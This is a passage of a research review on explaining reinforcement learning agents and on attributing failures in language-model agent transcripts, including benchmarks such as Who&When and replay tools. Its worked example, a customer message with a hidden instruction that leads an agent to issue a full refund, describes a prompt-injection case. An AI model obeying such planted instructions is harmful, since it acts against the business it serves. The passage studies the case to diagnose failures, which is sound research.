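The difference is large, but the comparison favours the method. The agents had trained only in the original kitchen, so the generated pictures probably showed much of what that kitchen looked like before the change. Participants could then find the answer by comparing two pictures. An ordinary picture of the original kitchen might have helped just as much.

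### Recording what the agent expects

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, want to explain an action by the future that the agent expects from it. They prove that, in general, this expected future can't be recovered from a trained agent's action values. For example, if two different paths both end in a reward of 2, the value at the start is 2 whichever path the agent expects to follow, so the value doesn't identify the path.

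Their solution is to record the expected future during training, in a *belief map*, H. This is a version of the successor representation, the table of expected future visits, that covers actions as well as states. It learns in step with Q:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a′) − H(s, a)],

where 1(s, a) counts the present visit and a′ is the action with the highest Q in the next state. If we multiply the expected visits by their rewards and add them up, we get Q. For the delivery robot's short route, the map would contain 0.8 on-time arrivals and 0.2 late ones, and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The match is exact at every step of training if both start at zero and the agent stores its values in a table.

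A belief map can reveal mistakes in an agent's beliefs that a simulation would not. In blackjack, an agent trained on a small, fixed set of experience stopped drawing cards too early. Its map showed that it overestimated the chance of going over 21. A simulation would have shown the real chance instead.

The guarantee doesn't cover neural networks. Yau and colleagues warn that attributing the wrong intention to an agent could lead someone to "correct" it in a harmful way. They didn't test whether the maps help people.

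### Alternatives that a user can act on

Some explanations describe a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently. In sequential tasks, a state can look similar and still be hard to reach, such as a position on the other side of a wall. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for alternative states using three criteria:

- *Reachability:* how few actions it takes to get there.
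- *Fidelity:* how likely the agent is to take those actions.
- *Stochastic certainty:* how likely the agent is to choose the desired action on arrival, given that the environment may have changed in the meantime.

The RACCER paper compares its method with an earlier one that generates alternative states as images, without considering how to reach them. In a small grid world where the agent has to shoot a dragon, the agent chose the stated action in all of RACCER's states, because RACCER's search discards any state where it doesn't. The agent chose the stated action in only 58% of the earlier method's states.

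The effect on people was much smaller. Among 121 participants, those who learned from RACCER's explanations predicted 76% of the agent's actions, significantly more than the 71% for the earlier method. But they were no better at choosing which of two agents suited a given preference (53% against 59%), and didn't find the explanations more trustworthy.

RACCER gives advice about the future, whereas *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) looks for changes to past actions that would have prevented a failure, such as a car crash. ACTER replays the episode in a simulator under the same random conditions to test whether a change would have prevented that failure. It also tests the changes under other conditions, because advice that works only in exactly the same traffic is of little use. The search favours small, recent changes, since a drastic one, such as never moving the car, would prevent the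 crash without helping anyone drive. In a highway simulation, ACTER found a way to avoid 89% of crashes.

Researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning agents only in simplified environments, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026).

### Satisfied but no better informed

ACTER's user study shows that explanations can get higher ratings without helping people more. Sixty people studied ten crashes with explanations and then diagnosed nine new ones without help. One group's explanations showed which actions to change and what to do instead, while the other's showed only which actions to change. The first group found the right action to change in 42.6% of cases and the right correction in 17.0%, compared with 42.2% and 18.5% for the second. Yet the first group rated their explanations as significantly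 more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt more confident that they understood the agent. Gajcin and Dusparic call this false confidence worrying, because people may rely on a system that they don't understand. They suggest that the task was too complex for non-experts and that experts might benefit more.

*Placebic* explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information, can also satisfy people. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found this in a study where an expert program gave advice about Social Security, and satisfaction was only weakly correlated with test performance. Trust ratings may add little to satisfaction ratings, because in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted it more, whichever of three kinds of explanation they got. High ratings for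 understanding and trust, like those that *CausalXRL* (2026) reports for its causal graphs, are therefore weak evidence that people understood the agent.

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), for example, participants gave an agent feedback, saw examples of how its behaviour had changed, and decided whether to let it act for them. Their satisfaction was about the same however the researchers chose the examples, but they delegated most often, and the final agents scored highest, when the examples highlighted the contrast between the old and new behaviour.

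*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals an agent was pursuing in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers had set the goals, so they knew the right answers. With four explanation methods, people were right 53.0%, 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so two of the methods were almost no help in identifying the agent's goal.

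### Explanations written by language models

Language models make this problem worse because they write fluently about agents whether or not they have good information. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own wrong answer persuasive.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to base the explanation on the agent's behaviour. They train a decision tree to imitate the agent, then have a language model put into words the rules that the tree applies in the current state. They tested the method on agents with hand-written rules, so they knew the real reasons for each action.

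In one test, a simulated rescue robot explored every room before clearing any rubble, and the researchers picked moments when its next move was also consistent with the opposite strategy. When GPT-4 was given the tree's rules, it identified the robot's strategy in 18 of 20 cases. It never identified the strategy when given a record of past states and actions instead, or no information about the robot's behaviour. Even with the rules, it identified the robot's immediate goal in only 7 of the 20 cases.

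Participants predicted the agent's actions more accurately with these explanations, and found them as helpful for making predictions as explanations by a human expert. But they struggled to notice when an explanation contained invented facts, so their approval is not a good check on whether an explanation is accurate.

In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write explanations, using rewards that imitate human judgements of explanations. Human and language-model evaluators predicted the agent's real decisions more accurately with these explanations than with those from other training methods. This result is important because such rewards could easily produce text that only sounds convincing.

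### Which explanations matched the agent?

Most of the user studies tested people's understanding, and the comparison with the agent, if there was one, was a separate experiment:

| Explanation | Comparison with the agent | Test with people |
|---|---|---|
| Action influence model (Madumal and colleagues) | The model predicted 57–95% of actions, depending on the task | Predict the next action |
| Distal explanation | The tree predicted 68–97% of actions in the same tasks | Predict the next action, or choose one's own |
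| Reverse world model | None | Find what had changed in the kitchen |
| Belief map (Yau and colleagues) | Proof of an exact match with Q, for tables only | None |
| RACCER | The agent chose the stated action in every generated state | Predict the next action; choose between agents |
| ACTER | None, although replays confirmed that the changes prevented the failure | Diagnose and correct new crashes |
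| Rules put into words (Zhang and colleagues) | An expert compared explanations with the agent's known rules | Predict the next action |

Some studies ask people about a surrogate for the agent. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning read a decision tree and worked out what it would do in Ms. Pac-Man. *ReShap* (2026) uses the same design with 50 people. If participants score well, that shows the tree is easy to read, but not that it describes the agent. In both papers, the tree played better than the agent's original policy, so the two acted differently in at least some states. The SILVER paper uses a separate score to measure how closely the tree matches the policy.

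Even a tree that predicts every action may give the wrong reason. Suppose the delivery robot avoids the town centre on market days, and markets take place every Saturday and on no other day. A tree that checks whether it is Saturday predicts the robot's route as well as one that checks for a market. A developer could find out which tree is right by simulating a market on a Wednesday.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test for language models that can include such cases. An observer predicts what a model will do on related inputs, with and without the model's explanation of its original answer. If the explanation is faithful, it should improve the predictions. The result depends on which related inputs the researchers choose, since a test that included only Saturdays would miss the robot's real reason. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*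 (2026) notes that conclusions about faithfulness can vary between tasks and models, and treats how to validate faithfulness as an open question.

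## Tests on language-model agents that look for the step that caused a failure

A language-model agent leaves a transcript of what it wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. When a run fails, the developer wants to know which step to fix. *Failure attribution* is the task of finding that step and, in a team of agents, the agent that took it.

Most researchers use the definition from Who&When, a benchmark released in 2025. It defines the step that caused a failure as the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This applies the but-for test to one step at a time and chooses the earliest step that passes. The definition also needs a limit on what counts as a correction. If a corrected first step could contain the answer to the whole task, the first step would be to blame in nearly every run.

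A person or a model can read the transcript and judge what correcting a step would have done, or a developer can change the step and rerun the agent from there.

### Reading the transcript

Who&When consists of 184 failed runs by teams of models on questions that require web searches, files and calculations. According to *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a program assembled the team for each task in 126 of the runs. These runs average about nine steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, in which an orchestrator gives instructions to agents that browse the web, read files and write code. Some of these runs have more than 100 steps. Human annotators read every transcript and marked the agent and the step responsible for the failure.

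When the benchmark came out, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of runs but the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models in October 2026. These are the shares of runs in which each model named the right step:

| Model | Short runs | Long runs |
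|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

In Jin and colleagues' tests, random guesses were right about 16% of the time on short runs and 6% on long ones, so these models do much better than chance. But the test was small. All the scores are multiples of 1/63 for short runs and 1/28 for long ones, which suggests that Opus 5 found the step in 32 of 63 short runs and 10 of 28 long ones. With only 28 long runs, its true accuracy on them could plausibly be from about 21% to 54%, and the order of the models means little.

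Reading a run in a more structured way can make up for using a weaker model. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a much older model, and found the step that caused the failure in 50.0% of short runs and 32.8% of long ones. Their method traces the wrong answer back through the steps that supplied its information, and separately looks for loops in which the agents repeat themselves without making progress. It picks up to four candidate steps, and the model then judges which one, if repaired, would have saved the run. Without the search for loops, accuracy on short runs fell to 33.3%.

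The method also follows rules about responsibility, such as when to blame a plan's author and when to blame the agent that carried it out. These rules can bring its answers closer to the annotators' habits without improving its predictions of what a correction would do. The benchmark can't distinguish closer agreement from better prediction, because its annotators also worked by reading. A high score on Who&When shows agreement with careful human readers, who may be wrong about what would have happened.

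A judge that can run code can gather more evidence. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which decides whether the agent or a defect in the task caused a failure on a software benchmark. Using GPT-5.2 Codex and a sandbox for running tests, AutoTriage agreed with human labels at 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while human annotators agreed with each other at 0.93. Running a test can show that a task was impossible, but it doesn't show how the agent would have continued after a different step.

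### What the activations of small models contain

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models contain information about the failing step that is missing from their answers. In seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, they recorded the internal activations at the last word of each step in a transcript. They then trained a *linear probe*, a classifier that scores each step by a weighted sum of its activations, to tell failing steps from the rest. On a new transcript, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

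The probes beat the best of three prompting methods for every model, on both short and long runs. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for prompting. On long runs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information that does not appear in their answers.

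The comparison favours the probes, however, because they were trained on labelled runs from the same benchmark and the prompted models were not. A probe might learn, for instance, that annotators tend to blame a certain kind of planning step. Some of the gap may therefore come from this training.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the models themselves can use the information. Attention heads are the components that select which parts of a text a model draws on. The researchers found heads that already concentrated on the failing step and connected them to the heads that contribute most to the model's answer. This change, called *grafting*, raised the Qwen model's accuracy on short runs from 14.3% to 30.2%, and it beat prompting for all seven models. Grafting needs no labels for a new transcript, although the researchers used labelled runs to choose the heads.

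Signals of this kind also work on runs that other people collected. Jin and colleagues trained a network called ReCast on the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model. The runs they used for training came from the same two team designs as Who&When, but three language models chose most of the labels by vote. ReCast found the annotated step in 45.4% of short Who&When runs and 33.3% of long ones.

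### Failures with a planted cause

Researchers can create failures whose cause they know, instead of asking annotators to find the cause. *Who&When Pro* (2026) starts with a successful run, replays it exactly up to some step, inserts an error there, and keeps the new run only if it fails. This produced 12,326 failures from 26 sets of tasks involving text, images and video.

A reader's accuracy on these runs depends heavily on the procedure. On a test set of 1,251 text runs, Jin and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna identified the planted step 63.6% of the time when it judged the steps one at a time, but only 33.3% when it received the whole transcript at once. Guessing gave 25.7%, because the runs average only about six steps. ReCast, trained on other runs from the same benchmark, reached 91.4%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent runs from its tests because attribution accuracy on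 them is already near its ceiling.

ReCast's score of 91% on runs with planted errors is about twice its score on Who&When. Shorter runs and training data that matches the test probably account for part of the difference. A planted error may also be easier to recognise than a natural one, since it interrupts a run that was going well, so the result doesn't show that ReCast would find the cause of 91% of ordinary failures.

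The labels can be wrong when agents behave randomly. Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time from a certain step, even when it has made no mistakes up to that point. If someone inserts a harmless change there and lets the agent continue, about 30% of the new runs will still fail, and the change would appear to have caused each failure. Running the agent from that step several times with the error and several times without it would show how much the error changed the failure rate.

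### Redrawing a step and running forward

Counting what appears in failed transcripts can mislead in the same way as a backward model. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) studied 9,199 runs in which an attack led an agent to act unsafely. Responses from online services had delivered the harmful content in 84.9% of these runs, but they delivered it in 84.6% of the tasks to begin with, so their high share among failures doesn't show that they are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no clear difference between services and local files.

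*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that tests a step by running the agent again. In its example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the money back, calls the refund tool and sends the customer a polite confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but it only carries out the agent's earlier decision.

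The tool works as follows:

1. Record the run, including everything the model saw before each action.
2. Choose a step, and keep all earlier actions as they were.
3. Let the same model choose its action at that step again.
4. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat the process many times.
5. Compare the share of bad outcomes with the original run, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

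A developer can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the message history or switch to another model.

Suppose that the model, when it sees the hidden instruction, decides to refund 40% of the time. Redrawing each step would then give these results:

| Step redrawn | What the agent does again afterwards | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Decision, refund, confirmation | 40% |
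| Decide to refund | Refund, confirmation | 40% |
| Issue the refund | Confirmation | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | Nothing | 100% |

Redrawing the harmless lookup seems to help as much as redrawing the decision, but only because the agent then has to decide again. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which here is the decision, and calls this step the *point of commitment*.

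This rule can select a different step from the Who&When definition. Suppose an agent copies a wrong number at step 2, then checks its work at step 5, where it catches such mistakes half the time. Redrawing step 5 saves half the runs, so Shah's rule selects the check, while Who&When's definition selects the copying error. The rule's result also depends on the number of re-runs. A final check that saves the run 5% of the time will usually look irrelevant after ten re-runs, but not after several hundred.

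Redrawing a step also misses mistakes that the model always makes. If the agent misreads a table the same way every time, the run still fails after every redraw, and the tool finds no effect at that step. A correction from outside the model would have revealed the problem.

The tool estimates Shapley values to divide the blame between steps. Shah tested this on an artificial case with three steps, in which the outcome is bad only if the first two both go wrong. Each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, so redrawing both lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.3² = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91. Measuring each step's effect separately and adding the results overstates this total. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which gives an effect of 0.91, and redrawing only the second gives 0.70, for a sum of 1.61. The point-of-commitment rule would assign all the blame to the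 second step. The Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps, close to the exact value of 0.455 each, and about 0 for the third.

Both of Shah's tests used artificial cases with known answers. They show that the calculations work, but not how often the tool finds the right step in real transcripts.

### Correcting a step instead of redrawing it

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a separate analyser model to correct the steps of failed runs. The analyser received the transcript, any error messages and the right answer to the task. Starting from the first step, it proposed a small correction to each step in turn, without giving away the solution, and the system simulated the rest of the run. The failing step was the first one whose correction led to success. They also planted errors in successful runs, and collected more than 2,000 labelled failures in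 total.

The search needs only one successful re-run to identify a step as the cause, so it can pick the wrong step by chance. Suppose that a re-run succeeds 20% of the time even when the correction is irrelevant, and that the real mistake is at the sixth step. The chance that at least one of the first five corrections appears to work is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so the search would usually identify a step that is too early. Repeating each re-run would reduce these errors but require more computation.

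Zhang and colleagues used the labelled failures to train AgenTracer-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that reads transcripts without re-running anything. It beat large models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, by up to 18.18% on Who&When. Jin and colleagues list AgenTracer-8B's step accuracy as 37.3% on short runs and 20.7% on long ones.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a long transcript at the points where the agents made a new plan. For each part, a language model reads the transcript and suggests what went wrong. The system then edits the plan or the orchestrator's instruction at that point, restores the earlier situation and lets the agents continue.

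These edits turned 18% of Magentic-One's failures into successes on one set of tasks and 28% on another. They did the same for 49% of a different agent team's failures on maths problems. The re-runs confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suggested explanations. The rest remained unresolved, partly because an edited instruction can test an explanation only if the agents follow it. Editing messages also can't give an agent an ability it lacks, such as searching within a web page.

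A success after an edit supports the explanation only if the agents would probably have failed again without the edit. Even then, the edit may have helped by adding a useful hint rather than by correcting a mistake in the original step.

### When a restored run has different luck

All these re-runs depend on restarting the agent from the situation it was really in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether a restart does this, using a simple program in place of a language model so that any difference had to come from the environment. The program's tools failed at random, 5% or 20% of the time. The researchers saved 24 situations mid-run, restored each from an identical snapshot, and compared what followed with the original run.

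The restored runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 situations at the lower failure rate and in 20 of 24 at the higher one. A computer draws its random numbers from a fixed sequence, and the snapshots did not record the original run's position in it, so the restored runs started again at the beginning. Suppose the sequence gives two successful tool calls and then a failure. If the snapshot comes after the second call, the original run's next call fails, but the restored run's next call succeeds.

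When the researchers restored the position as well, all 24 situations matched at both failure rates. Comparing restored copies with each other had not revealed the error, because all the copies started from the same wrong position and so always agreed. Comparing final grades would also have missed it, because the program retried each failed tool until it worked and so always reached the same result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences would change the outcome for a language model.

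They propose that researchers publish a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original when nobody has changed anything. They found no such certificate for DoVer, Causal Agent Replay or Who&When Pro.

How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the question. Shah's tool draws new random numbers in every re-run, so like C3 it answers a what-if question, for which new numbers are fine if they have the right probabilities. A hindsight counterfactual must reuse the random numbers from the original run, as in Kim and colleagues' dinosaur game.

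Restoring the random stream is not always enough for that. If the alternative action leads to an extra tool call, that call uses up a random number, and every later call gets the number meant for the one after it. A designer could avoid this by giving each tool its own random sequence. This choice determines which events in the two runs share random numbers, and it is an assumption about the mechanism, like the one that links delays on the robot's two routes. Shah notes that sharing random numbers between branches is hard for language models because their contexts soon diverge.

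### Costs, side effects and changing models

Reading a transcript takes much less computation than re-running the agent. A model can read a 30-step transcript in one call, or in 30 calls if it judges each step separately. Redrawing each step and running the agent forward 20 times from each would take 20 × (30 + 29 + … + 1) = 9,300 actions. DoVer reduces the computation by re-running only from suspected steps, but it can then miss a cause that wasn't among them.

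Re-running the refund agent on a live payment system would issue more refunds. Shah uses simulated tools that affect nothing and leaves real side effects out of scope. Simulated tools work well while the agent repeats recorded calls, but if it searches for something new, someone has to supply a plausible result. With real tools, it may be impossible to restore the state of a website that the developer doesn't control.

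The model can also respond differently to the same input. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 responses matched. Four responses are too few to estimate how often mismatches occur, but developers who rely on hosted models may be unable to replay a run exactly. They can still answer what-if questions by averaging over many re-runs, as long as the company hasn't changed the model.

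It seems sensible for most developers to read the log of the failed run first, and then re-run the agent only from the most suspicious steps, in an environment where mistakes do no harm.

### More than one culprit

Both approaches usually look for a single step that caused the failure, but there may not be one. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had tried several strategies, and each attempt contained its own mistake. In five, the agents had failed to coordinate. For example, an orchestrator told a web agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

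GPT-5's answers matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, and GPT-4o's matched in 44% and 24%. Low scores on Who&When therefore partly reflect doubtful labels. The size of the effect is less certain, because Ma and colleagues noticed the problem while comparing models' answers with the labels. They may therefore have been more likely to question labels that the models' answers didn't match.

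Re-running removes the dependence on annotators, but it may not identify a single step as the cause. On the morning when the delivery robot skipped its charge and drove into the market, either mistake was enough to make it late, so it would still have been late if only one had been corrected. A search like AgenTracer's would find no step responsible for the failure. In other runs, correcting any one of several steps would prevent the failure, and choosing the earliest is only a convention. A developer may care more about which correction is easiest to make permanent.

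### Whether the answers improve the agents

The most direct evidence that diagnoses help agents comes from AgenTracer. Zhang and colleagues gave its diagnoses to two existing multi-agent systems, MetaGPT and MaAS, and the systems' performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. DoVer's repaired runs also show that a diagnosis can help an agent complete a task it has just failed.

Neither result by itself shows that finding the right step produced the gain, because an agent that gets feedback also gets another attempt and a reminder that something went wrong. Comparisons with feedback that points to the wrong step, or with a message of the same length but no useful content, would help separate these effects. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention one method, REFLECT, that includes both controls.

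Correct attribution may matter even more when developers train agents on their failures. *Verifying the Verifiers* warns that training on defective tasks as if the agent had made an error teaches it the wrong lesson. Developers can avoid some of this by removing such tasks, and to do that they only need to judge whether the agent was at fault, not which step caused the failure. TriGRPO and C3, the training methods that re-run alternative actions at many steps, also don't need to identify a single step as the cause.
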